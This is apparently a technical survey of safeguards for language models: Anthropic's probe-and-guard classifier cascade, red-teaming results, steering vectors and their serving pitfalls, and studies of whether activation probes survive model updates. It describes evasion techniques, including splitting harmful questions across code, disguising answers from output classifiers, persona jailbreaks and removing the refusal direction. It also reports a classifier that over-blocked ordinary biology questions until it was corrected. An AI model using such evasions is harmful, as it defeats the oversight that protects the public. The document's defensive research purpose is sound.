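Further testing by Cunningham and colleagues exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could split a harmful question into harmless-looking functions scattered through a program, then tell the model to reassemble it. They could also have the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so that a classifier checking only the answer did not flag it. Such tricks make the model less useful to the attacker. On a set of difficult science questions, one of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, but another reduced it only to 49%.

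The solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the model's output together with the prompt. The researchers reused Anthropic's existing prompt classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5, and gave it the whole exchange without any special training. This used about 50% more compute than the old pair of separate prompt and answer classifiers, because the old answer classifier was smaller than Haiku.

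In the first cascade, a classifier about a third the size of Haiku 4.5 read every exchange and passed about 10% to a fine-tuned Haiku 4.5. The system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone. Much of that reduction came from updating the second classifier and the way it ran, which cut compute threefold even without a cascade. The researchers set the first-stage threshold to flag nearly all known attacks and the second-stage threshold to meet the 0.1% target on WildChat.

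### Training the first-stage probe

The next version, Constitutional Classifiers++, replaced the small first-stage classifier with a linear probe on Claude's activations. To train it, the researchers reused about a quarter of the synthetic exchanges, since adding more made no difference. In their experiments, the labels were scores between 0 and 1, rather than yes or no, from a larger guard model fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4.

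Each label describes a whole exchange, but the probe has to produce a score after every token. Many harmful exchanges begin innocently. If training penalized the probe for every token it scored as harmless in a harmful exchange, it would learn to give ordinary openings higher harm scores.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the training error at each token by e^z, where z is the probe's smoothed score there, and scale the weights to add up to 1. If a harmful exchange has two tokens that score −3 and 2, their weights are about 0.7% and 99.3%, so the harmless opening hardly affects training. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts nearly all the weight on the highest score, so one confident mistake adds a lot to the training error. This penalty suits a system in which a single flag stops the rest of the answer. The probe did best with both the weighting and the smoothing.

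On about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers, the probe performed nearly as well as the fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 while using almost no compute, but it flagged more harmless science questions. The two classifiers tended to make different mistakes, and together they let through fewer attacks than either did alone.

In the production version, the final score for an exchange that the probe escalates is

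z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_guard.

With weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the guard, a probe score of 3 and a guard score of −2 give a final score of 0.75. A more confident guard score of −4 would lower it to −0.15. The researchers don't explain how they chose these weights. In earlier experiments, they chose such weights using the same attacks they tested on, but an even split worked almost as well, so the exact values probably matter little.

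In Anthropic's cascade, a high probe score always triggers a check by the guard, whereas in Google DeepMind's, a high enough score flags the prompt without a second check.

### Shadow deployment and red-teaming

An operator can test a safeguard before it blocks anyone through shadow deployment, running it on live traffic and recording its decisions without acting on them. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the guard, and the full system flagged 0.05%, which it would have refused.

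A flag rate can include correct flags as well as false positives. Live traffic isn't labeled in advance, so some of those 500 may have been real attempts to get help with weapons. Shadow deployment measures how often users would notice the safeguard and what it costs to run. It can't measure how many attacks get through, so Anthropic paid red-teamers up to $35,000 for jailbreaks. Each jailbreak had to work on eight test questions. The researchers counted a high-risk vulnerability when one attack got answers to more than five of the questions that were each at least half as complete as those from a model with no safeguards.

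| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Live traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe and guard | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues report about 40 times less computing than the exchange classifier, their most compute-intensive version, and about 29 times less than the older pair of classifiers. Anthropic puts the remaining computing at about 1% of that for Claude Opus 4.

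The paper reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for the final system, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 system. The improvement is smaller against the researchers' own rebuild of the 2025 design, which refused only 0.073%. The final system refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones. Anthropic measured the systems on different models and at different times, so gaps this small may be due to differences in traffic.

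The security results are encouraging because more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming produced no jailbreak that answered all eight questions at half the detail of an unprotected model. However, one vulnerability is too few for a precise comparison, since 198,000 queries would have turned up one or two at the rate of the cascade without a probe. The bounty programme also found no universal jailbreak for the earlier cascade, but expert red-teamers outside the programme later found some with automated tools and a lot of work.

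### New models and new rules

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company has since extended this two-stage design to cyberattacks. The developers started with examples of harmful exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks they worried about most, and then repeatedly added attacks from automated red-teamers. They gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts on its own. Anthropic has also described running more powerful classifiers outside the live request path to look for jailbreaks, which could provide further examples.

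Opus 5 uses the cyber classifier from an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, with one rule changed so that users may ask Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The card's description of these safeguards gives no version number and doesn't mention whether Anthropic retrained the probe for Opus 5. The guard could be used with Opus 5 unchanged, but the probe depends on the model's activations.

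The same weights can also be deployed with different safeguards, so knowing the checkpoint is not enough to know which safeguards a user faces. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as the same underlying model. Vetted partners get Mythos 5, while the public gets Fable 5, which has additional protection against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

Safeguards can also change while the model stays the same. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked and passed to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the correction, which took several weeks. The company rewrote the constitution with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, asked experts for comments, produced new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still reacted to dangerous requests. In Anthropic's own tests, about 85% fewer biology questions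 went to the weaker model. The announcement has no comparable figure for harmful requests that the new classifier misses.

Such before-and-after figures are hard to interpret when the rules also change. Anthropic reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1, and attributes part of the drop to now allowing the model to search for vulnerabilities. Without results for the old and new classifiers under the same rules, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from a better classifier and how much from a more permissive policy.

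### The files that each pipeline ships

The two pipelines end in similar sets of files, but a new checkpoint of the protected model affects them differently.

| Artifact | Google DeepMind's study | Anthropic's production system | Depends on the protected model's checkpoint? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe weights | Small neural network with ten attention heads, one layer of activations | Linear probe | Yes |
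| Pooling rule | Highest ten-token average | Exponential moving average | The rule can stay, but needs testing again |
| First-stage thresholds | Two | One, for escalation | Yes, through the probe's scores |
| Second classifier | Gemini 2.5 Flash and a written prompt | Fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not directly |
| Mixing weights | None | 0.55 and 0.45 | Yes, through the probe's scores |
| Final threshold | None, as Flash returns a verdict | One | Yes, through the mixed score |

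In Google DeepMind's study, Gemini 2.5 Flash is both the model that the probe protects and the second classifier. If Google replaced it in both roles, the probe and the second classifier would change at the same time, and the classifier's prompt might work less well with the new model. Anthropic's guard is a separate model, so it can stay fixed while Claude changes.

The labelled text used for the probes doesn't depend on a particular model checkpoint. After an update, Google DeepMind's researchers could run their 3,175 training prompts through the new model and retrain the probes, which is quick because those prompts are short. They couldn't reuse the activations saved from the old model, including those for the million-token test prompts. Anthropic could also keep its constitution and synthetic exchanges after an update.

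After retraining a probe, developers also have to check its thresholds and, in Anthropic's system, the mixing weights. If the retrained probe produced scores twice as large for the same exchanges, its stored weight of 0.55 would have the effect of 1.10, and the guard, still weighted at 0.45, would have much less influence on what the system refuses.

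## How do steering vectors get from example prompts to the serving engine?

With a steering vector, the serving system edits the model's activations during generation to make the answer show more or less of some trait, such as toxicity. Probes and guard classifiers assess an exchange without changing how the model computes its answer. No developer appears to have confirmed publicly that it uses steering as a production safeguard. Kramár et al. and Cunningham et al. describe systems that rely on probes and guard classifiers, and the evidence on steering comes from open models.

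### From paired prompts to a vector

The usual method starts with pairs of texts that differ mainly in the trait. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, used 100 pairs for each trait they wanted to control in summaries. They ran every text through the model, recorded the activation h of the last token at a chosen layer, averaged each group and subtracted:

v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without the trait).

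At runtime, the serving system adds a multiple of v to the activation:

h' = h + αv.

The number α is the strength. A positive α gives more of the trait and a negative α gives less.

Suppose two texts with the trait have the activations (4, 1) and (6, 3), and the paired texts without it have (1, 2) and (3, 2). The means are (5, 2) and (2, 2), and subtracting the second from the first gives v = (3, 0). With α = −0.5, the system adds αv to a new activation of (5, 4) and gets (3.5, 4).

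Choosing the token takes some care. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) extracted vectors for whether a model treats a prompt as a test. It found that fixed token positions often landed on padding or the end-of-text marker, so it used the closing parenthesis after the model's multiple-choice answer and adjusted the position for each model.

Other methods average over whole answers. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for the direction that separates a model's normal assistant character from other characters it can play. Three open models answered 240 questions in 275 roles, with five different instructions per role, and a second model judged whether each answer really adopted the role. The axis is the mean activation of the default assistant minus the mean of the fully adopted roles. A much smaller sample may be enough.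 *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) used 30 roles and 50 questions and got almost the same axis for one of these models, Qwen3-32B, with a cosine similarity of 0.964 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

Anthropic's 2025 persona vectors method automates the choice of examples. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a written description of a trait to produce the two groups of activations. Developers can then use the vector to suppress or monitor the trait.

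### Adding, removing and capping

Adding a steering vector shifts every activation by the same amount, even when no change is needed. Two other edits depend on how far the activation already extends along the vector's direction. This is the projection, h·u, where h is the activation and u is the steering vector scaled to length 1.

| Edit | Formula | Projection of 3 becomes | Projection of 7 becomes |
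| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add 2u | h + 2u | 5 | 9 |
| Remove the direction | h − (h·u)u | 0 | 0 |
| Cap at a minimum of 5 | h − u·min(h·u − 5, 0) | 5 | 7 |

Researchers often test a direction by removing it. For example, *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) removes the direction associated with refusal from every activation, an edit that would also be useful to an attacker, and measures how much less the model refuses.

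Lu and colleagues proposed the third edit, activation capping. Their version sets a minimum, despite its name. It raises activations that have drifted too far from the assistant character and leaves the rest unchanged. The minimum is the 25th percentile of projections in their collected answers. They capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen3-32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, because capping a single layer had too little effect.

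This cut harmful answers to persona jailbreaks, which tell the model to play a harmful character, by nearly 60%. Scores on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence didn't fall. The researchers chose the layers and the minimum by comparing results on these same tests, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic. The reduction is also relative, so a jailbreak that worked 80% of the time would still work 32% of the time after a 60% reduction.

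The 25th percentile is close to the average projection of an ordinary assistant answer, which leaves little margin. Yoo and colleagues extracted the axis separately in 31 languages and found that only the English default lay above the English minimum. Capping would therefore change the model's typical behaviour in the other 30 languages, most of all in those with little text on the web. They did not measure the quality of capped answers, so how much capping would harm the answers in practice is unknown.

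The English direction transferred better to other languages. In nine languages, adding the axis cut harmful help on one persona jailbreak from 51.1% to 22.9%. Using each language's own axis instead of the English one changed the result by only about two percentage points. An operator might therefore be able to use one vector for all languages but need a separate minimum for each.

### What does steering cost?

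Braun and colleagues tested 13 models and found that edits at strengths above 2 clearly damaged the text. The models first made up facts that fitted the trait, then repeated words associated with it. Larger models tolerated stronger edits, but a written instruction controlled their summaries about as well as a vector did, with almost no loss of quality, so an operator should try an instruction first.

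The survey *From Weights to Activations* (2026) cites a loss of only 2–4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, for vectors of this kind. It also notes that the range of usable strengths is often narrow.

Multiple-choice tests can miss the damage, though. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, found that MMLU accuracy stayed flat at every strength when they edited only the last token. Each question takes one pass through the model, so it received only one edit. When they edited every token, accuracy fell from 80% to 36%. They switched to mathematics problems that the model solves in writing, where the edits accumulate as it writes the answer.

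An average can also hide inputs on which steering does nothing or has the opposite effect. *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) attributes these failures to using one fixed direction when the effective direction varies with the input. In its tests on Llama 2 7B, a single-layer vector raised accuracy on the trait "interest in science" from 48.2% to 78.4% but left accuracy on narcissism at 50.2%.

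### What to store with the vector

The vector file is a list of numbers, and the serving system needs several other settings to use it as the developer tested it.

| Setting | Example | Possible result of a mismatch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checkpoint and precision | The released weights at 16 bits | The trait has a different direction, or the activations a different length |
| Chat template | The model's own template | The edit reaches the wrong tokens |
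| Layer | 16 of 32 | The vector doesn't match the trait's direction there |
| Position in the block | After the layer's last step | Part of the layer doesn't process the edit |
| Token positions | Every token | The effect and the damage both change |
| α and the length of v | α = 4, length 2 | The edit is too weak or too strong |
| Sign | Positive α means more refusal | The safeguard weakens refusal |

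The position within the layer needs its own entry because each layer has two main steps, attention and then a small feed-forward network. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) trained a vector to improve mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B and added it just before the last layer. Adding the same vector after the last layer's attention step instead kept only about 70% of the benefit.

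The strength depends on the scale of the activations. With α = 4 and a vector of length 2, the edit has length 8, which is a 10% change to activations of length 80. If an update doubles the activations' length to 160, the same file changes them by only 5%. The minimum stored for capping doesn't grow with the activations either, so a projection of 3, which the cap used to raise to 5, would become 6 and pass unedited.

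Differences between models are much larger than this. Bhandari and Wade measured average activation lengths of 9.4 in Llama 3.1 8B and 403.3 in Gemma 2 9B, at layers halfway through each model. An edit of length 8 would be 85% of the average length in Llama and 2% in Gemma. Lu and colleagues correct for scale by setting the strength of added vectors relative to the average activation length. The developer then has to measure that average again for each checkpoint, and rescaling doesn't help if the direction has changed.

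### Loading the vector

With vLLM Hook, the plug-in for reading and editing activations in vLLM, developers prepare the steering vector beforehand. They specify its path in a configuration file, along with the steering method, strength and layers. A request can override these settings.

*EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) presents another system built on vLLM. The system includes ready-made vectors for eight areas, among them safety, truthfulness and personality, and accepts steering settings with each request. Editing all 28 layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model reduced batch throughput by 12.3% for short outputs and 6.5% for long ones. Xu and colleagues call the system production-ready, but they support this with benchmarks and examples rather than a deployment. Steering can also be crude. In one demonstration, a model steered with a happiness vector was asked to comfort someone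 whose dog had died, and it called the loss a joyful occasion.

*vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in published from a UK government code repository, accepts the vector itself in the request, along with the layers, token positions and scale to use. The plug-in edits only that request's part of a batch, so researchers can run many experiments on one server at the same time.

This design suits research, but it makes the vector a runtime input. The vector may reach the model without being evaluated first, and a caller could send one that weakens refusal. Braun and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model became much more toxic at moderate steering strengths only when they combined a steering vector with a prompt encouraging toxicity. A caller who controls the vector and the prompt could do the same. vLLM-Lens can also return activations, which would let a caller extract new vectors from paired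 prompts.

A public service therefore needs separate permissions for sending prompts and for steering. The operator could strip steering fields from outside requests and let users choose, at most, from a list of tested vectors with a fixed range of strengths. vLLM Hook's overrides need the same restrictions, since a request that sets the strength to zero would switch off a steering safeguard without changing its file.

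### Cached prefixes

Many requests begin with the same text, such as a long system prompt. Inference engines can avoid reprocessing it by storing intermediate results called keys and values, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. Steering changes these results. If the system edits the activations at every token after layer 16 of a 32-layer model, the keys and values in layers 17 to 32 will differ from those of an unsteered run.

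An engine that identifies a cached prefix only by its text could reuse unsteered results in a steered request, leaving part of the prompt unsteered. It could also reuse steered results in a request that should have no steering. Steering only newly generated tokens avoids the problem for the first prompt, but in a longer conversation the steered answer becomes part of the next prefix, so the problem can recur.

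The cache should therefore distinguish between vectors, strengths, layers and token positions, or the operator should turn off prefix caching for steered requests. The vLLM-Lens project page doesn't address this. An operator can check for this problem by sending the same steered request twice, once with an empty cache and once after an unsteered request with the same opening. With random sampling turned off, a clear difference between the two answers would suggest a caching fault.

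### Can a vector survive a model update?

The most direct evidence is on quantisation. In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov (2026) fitted steering edits against toxicity on two models of about 2 billion parameters, then applied them to 4-bit versions of those models. For all four methods, including difference of means, reusing the old edit never left significantly more toxicity than fitting a new one. The statistical uncertainty still allows for a loss of up to 14% of the toxicity that remained with difference of means.

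Bhandari and Wade's results help explain why reusing a vector at a different precision can work. They extracted vectors separately at each precision from four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the 4-bit vectors had cosine similarities of 0.945 to 0.990 with the 16-bit ones. But quantisation can reduce accuracy even without steering: 4-bit Mistral 7B solved 36.5% of the mathematics problems, compared with 54.5% at 16 bits.

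The effects of fine-tuning are less predictable. Sinii and colleagues moved vectors between related versions of a model and compared the resulting improvement in mathematics with the improvement each version got from its own vectors.

| Vectors trained on | Used in | Share of the improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | Instruct version | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | Instruct version | 74% |
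| Qwen2.5-7B, base | Instruct version | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | Mathematics version | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Instruct version | −34% |

In the last case, the model did worse with the vectors than without them. Sinii and colleagues trained these vectors for mathematics rather than a safety trait, and used reinforcement learning instead of subtracting means. The table shows that a vector may not carry over, but because of these differences it doesn't estimate how a refusal vector would perform.

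The refusal direction moves during fine-tuning. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked it in three models during instruction training and found a steady drift, fastest early on and strong in the later layers. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* extracts the direction again from each checkpoint and compares its length and angle with the original. Developers can do the same if they keep their prompt pairs, and a new extraction takes little computation. They would still have to choose the steering strength again and repeat the safety tests. None of these studies reports reusing an old safety vector after fine-tuning and counting the harmful answers, which is the most important test for a safeguard.

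Moving a vector to a different model takes more work. *VERS* (2026) took a direction that shortens reasoning in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and applied it to much larger models, but had to fit a map between the models' activations and tune the strength each time. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) studied small models trained from different random starting points and found that a vector transferred between them without a map could have the opposite of its intended effect. It corrected this by fitting a rotation between the two models' activations and applying it to the vector first.

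## What happens to a frozen probe when the model is updated?

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open chat models, froze the probes, and applied them to updated versions of the same models. Old steering vectors have not yet had this kind of test.

### Duan's benchmark

Duan trained linear probes on Google's Gemma-2-2B-it and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to detect harmful prompts, personal data, high-stakes situations, and prompts that a model should refuse. The refusal prompts come from XSTest, a public set that pairs dangerous questions with similar-sounding harmless ones, such as how to kill a Python process. The high-stakes prompts are synthetic.

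Each task had up to 1,000 prompts, and Duan kept 30% for testing. The probes used the activation of the last token of the chat-formatted prompt, at layer 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 or 24. For every task and layer, Duan trained five probes on different random subsets of the training prompts.

Five of the twelve updates were quantisation methods. Three were LoRA add-ons, trained on general instructions, safety data or the removal of personal data, and another three were the same add-ons merged into the weights. The last was a safety add-on for a model already quantised to 4 bits, a combination called QLoRA.

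A cell is one combination of model, task, update, layer and training subset. The full design has 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 cells. Three quantisation methods had no public Gemma version, which removes 360 cells and leaves 2,520.

Let A_old and A_new be the probe's AUROC on the same test prompts before and after the update. Duan fixed three criteria before the full run:

- A cell is eligible if A_old ≥ 0.75, and all 2,520 were.
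- It has a big drop if A_new − A_old ≤ −0.05.
- It is an operational failure if A_new < 0.70.

A probe that falls from 0.99 to 0.93 therefore has a big drop but is not an operational failure.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8-bit or 4-bit quantisation (bitsandbytes) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.46% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantisation (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.33% | 0% |
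| Quantisation of weights and activations (W8A8) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.83% | 0% |
| LoRA, loaded separately | 720 | −0.037 | 43.33% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.19% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Quantisation methods are designed to preserve the model's outputs, and Duan suggests that this keeps the activations nearly unchanged too. Fine-tuning is not constrained to preserve the outputs. Merging an add-on into the model made almost no difference, and nearly the same cells failed whether or not it was merged, so the damage to the probe comes from the change in the weights, not from how the operator serves them.

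Duan's claim that QLoRA is especially damaging rests on an uneven comparison, because the LoRA rows average over three kinds of training data while the QLoRA row includes only safety data. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, used the same refusal data for both methods and found no consistent difference. On Qwen2.5-7B with 256 training examples, LoRA lowered the AUROC of ordinary probes by 8.1 points and QLoRA lowered it by 4.8 (a point is 0.01). With 512 examples, the drops were 5.1 and 5.8 points.

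A frozen probe that still works after an update doesn't show that the model is still safe. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent study of compressed models in which a frozen harm probe could keep its AUROC, but this did not guarantee that the model still refused harmful requests.

### Which probes suffer most?

| Task | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Median change in true-positive rate at 1% false positives | Big drops | Operational failures |
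| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful prompts | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 7.9% | 0% |

These rates include the quantised models, so they understate the effect of fine-tuning. Probes for personal data had 360 big drops, and quantisation caused 16 across all tasks. Fine-tuning therefore caused at least 344 of the 360, which means that at least 82% of the fine-tuned cells for that task had a big drop.

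Duan's explanation is that personal data is a narrow feature of the text, and fine-tuning may displace a narrow feature more easily than a broad one such as harmfulness. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates also trained the models directly on handling personal data.

True-positive rates fell much further than AUROC. The high-stakes probe's AUROC fell by 0.014, but its true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 11.7 percentage points. The true-positive rates are rough, because in a test set with 150 benign prompts, only one or two score above the threshold. They also assume a threshold that gives a 1% false-positive rate after the update, but the stored threshold may give a different rate.

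Duan's refusal probe held up well even after safety training, so changing a behaviour doesn't necessarily break the probe for it. But in Bakker and Louizos's experiments, which also used XSTest, ordinary probes lost 5 to 10 points after refusal training. Their figures are means for fine-tuned models only, whereas Duan's are medians that include quantisation, and the training data differed. It would be risky to exempt refusal probes from testing because of Duan's result.

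### Representation drift

An update could lower a probe's AUROC because the model stops representing the difference between harmful and benign prompts, or because it represents that difference along another direction. To tell which had happened, Duan trained new probes on the updated models' activations in 42 cells. The new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC, so most of the information had survived. The change in its direction is called representation drift.

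Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, works out how much a rotation should cost. Suppose the activations of harmful and benign prompts form two equal, round Gaussian clouds. Let d′ be the distance between their centres divided by their spread. Then

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the update rotates the direction between the centres by an angle θ and changes nothing else, the frozen probe keeps only the part of the separation that still lies along its weights, d′·cos θ.

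For d′ = 3, AUROC is 0.983 with no rotation, 0.967 at 30°, 0.856 at 60° and 0.5 at 90°, so a moderate rotation lowers it only slightly. Adding the same vector to every activation does not change AUROC, because every score moves by the same amount, but a fixed threshold would then flag a different share of prompts.

Real probes can keep more of their separation than this formula predicts. Tsatsos measured rotations of about 31° to 35° in four distilled models. At those angles the formula predicts that 82% to 86% of the separation would remain, but the frozen probes kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation probably lay in directions that don't affect the probes' output, so the angle between an old and a new direction is a poor test of whether a probe still works.

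*Feature Drift*, one of the few peer-reviewed studies on this question, supports a similar account with a different tool, sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a dictionary of recognisable concepts. A dictionary from the base model could still describe the chat model's activations, but individual concepts became active on different inputs.

Duan also checked whether an unlucky training run or the choice of token explained the losses. Three safety add-ons from different random seeds gave similar results, with median changes at most 0.024 apart. In a small test of 12 cells, probes on the model's response lost 0.082 AUROC, compared with 0.030 for probes on the prompt. Probes that score an answer as the model writes it may therefore need more frequent checks.

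### Repairing a probe without labels

If the update has only changed where the activations encode the information the probe uses, a developer may be able to correct for this with label-free realignment. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and used the pairs of activations to fit a map A from the new activations to the old ones. The frozen probe then scores A·h_new(x) instead of h_new(x).

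Suppose one prompt has the activation (2, 0) in the old model and (0, 2) in the new one, and another has (0, 1) in the old model and (−1, 0) in the new one. The map that turns each new activation into the old one is

A(p, q) = (q, −p).

Suppose the frozen probe has weights w = (1, 0) and no constant. In the new model, a harmful prompt has activation (0.5, 3) and a benign prompt has activation (1, −2). Without the map, their scores are 0.5 and 1, so the benign prompt ranks higher. The map changes the activations to (3, −0.5) and (−2, −1), which score 3 and −2, so the ranking is correct again.

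The developer can multiply the probe's weights by the transpose of A once and store the result, because w·(A·h) = (Aᵀw)·h. The serving system then doesn't have to apply the map for each request. In the example, the new weights are (0, 1). If the probe standardises its inputs, the developer also has to fold the stored means and standard deviations into the new weights and constant.

Duan tested the method on 216 cells. The frozen probe didn't need repair in 105 of them, and realignment repaired it in all of the other 111: 51 for personal data, 27 for harmful prompts, 24 for high-stakes situations and 9 for refusal. Random maps and maps fitted to mismatched pairs made the probes much worse.

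Duan counts a probe as repaired if it recovers half of its lost AUROC or reaches a final AUROC above 0.70. This is generous, since a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.65 would count as repaired at 0.71. The actual results were much better. Personal-data probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates, and harmful-prompt probes returned to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951. AUROC measures ranking, so these results don't establish that the stored threshold works again.

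*Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* gives the idea some support, reporting that learned maps could carry steering vectors for refusal from one model to another. But Shire and Kim describe a concurrent study of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B in which realignment closed much of the gap but sometimes performed worse than a newly trained probe, or worse than the old probe left unchanged. Duan's perfect score may not hold for larger changes to a model.

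Realignment also requires the old model, or at least its saved activations for the paired prompts. A developer who still has the labelled training prompts can retrain the probe instead. Realignment is more useful to an operator who received only the finished probe, or whose labelled data is too sensitive to use again.

### Predicting which probes will fail

An operator with many probes may not have time to test them all after each update. Duan therefore trained models to predict how much a probe's AUROC would change, without testing it on the updated model. The inputs included the task, the layer, the type of update, the probe's original performance, and measurements of the old activations, such as the distance between the two classes.

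The baseline was a lookup table that predicts the average result from similar past cells. Duan scored both methods by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the predicted and actual losses are in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Left out of the training data | Best lookup table | Best trained predictor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |
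| One task | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 |

The predictor helps most with a new kind of update and least with a new model, although an operator replacing a checkpoint most needs help with a new model. The study included only two models, so the predictor could learn little about how models differ. Most of its predictive power also came from basic facts about the cell, which alone gave a correlation of 0.669 in a separate comparison. Adding all the other inputs raised the correlation only to 0.703.

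The ranking can still save time. When operators can retest only 30% of the cells, testing in the predictor's order finds up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than using a lookup table or random order. Duan recommends using the ranking to decide what to test first, not to replace testing.

### Describing activations by their distance to anchors

Bakker and Louizos tried to make the probe less dependent on the model's coordinates in the first place. They store a set of anchor prompts and describe each new activation h by its angle to every anchor's activation a_i:

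r_i = arccos( h·a_i / (|h| |a_i|) ).

For example, with anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the activation (3, 4) becomes the angles 53° and 37°. The probe then takes a weighted sum of the angles. A local version measures the angles at one layer, while a global version first joins the activations from several layers into one long vector.

The experiment on model updates used probes trained on XSTest and two Qwen models fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. The global probe used the same six layers as Duan's study, and the other columns average the results of six single-layer probes.

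| Model and update | Ordinary probe | Global anchors | Local anchors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit quantisation | −3.6 | −0.3 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, LoRA, 256 examples | −9.7 | −3.3 | −6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, QLoRA, 512 examples | −9.8 | −3.3 | −7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit quantisation | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA, 256 examples | −8.1 | −0.3 | −13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QLoRA, 512 examples | −5.8 | −1.2 | −7.5 |

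The numbers are changes in AUROC, in points. Global anchors almost eliminated the loss on the larger model but still left a loss of 3 to 4 points on the smaller one after fine-tuning. Local anchors helped on the smaller model but made things worse on the larger one. Since anchors at a single layer didn't help reliably, much of the benefit may come from combining six layers. The experiment didn't include an ordinary probe on the same six layers joined together, which would show how much.

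These results use the anchors' activations from the old model. Running the anchor prompts through the new model instead would keep all the angles unchanged if the update rotated every activation. Doing so helped the local probes on Qwen2.5-7B, where the largest loss fell from 13.0 to 6.7 points, but it often hurt the global probes. On the smaller model with 512 LoRA examples, their loss rose from 3.6 to 6.5 points. The developer therefore has to store the old anchor activations as an artifact with the probe.

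Anchors also make it possible to move a probe to an unrelated model, even one with activations of a different length, as long as the new model processes the anchor prompts. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to predict whether a guard classifier would label a model's answer unsafe. With probes from other models in the same group, average AUROC fell from 94.9 to 86.4 on the BeaverTails dataset and from 87.5 to 83.6 on Toxic-chat. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which was outside the group, the transferred probes reached only 57.5 on BeaverTails and 66.9 on Toxic-chat. The BeaverTails figure is very uncertain because the newer models gave few unsafe answers.

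Transfer also depends on direction. On MMLU, a probe for correct answers trained on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 94.8 on a 70-billion-parameter one, close to the larger model's own 96.0. A probe moved from the larger model to the smaller one performed near chance.

### From a base model to a chat model

Duan's updates all start from a finished chat model. Developers make such a model by post-training a base model, which has only learned to continue text, in several stages. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, then train on comparisons between answers, and may add reinforcement learning. The OLMo series of open models includes a public checkpoint for each stage, so researchers can see which stages change the activations.

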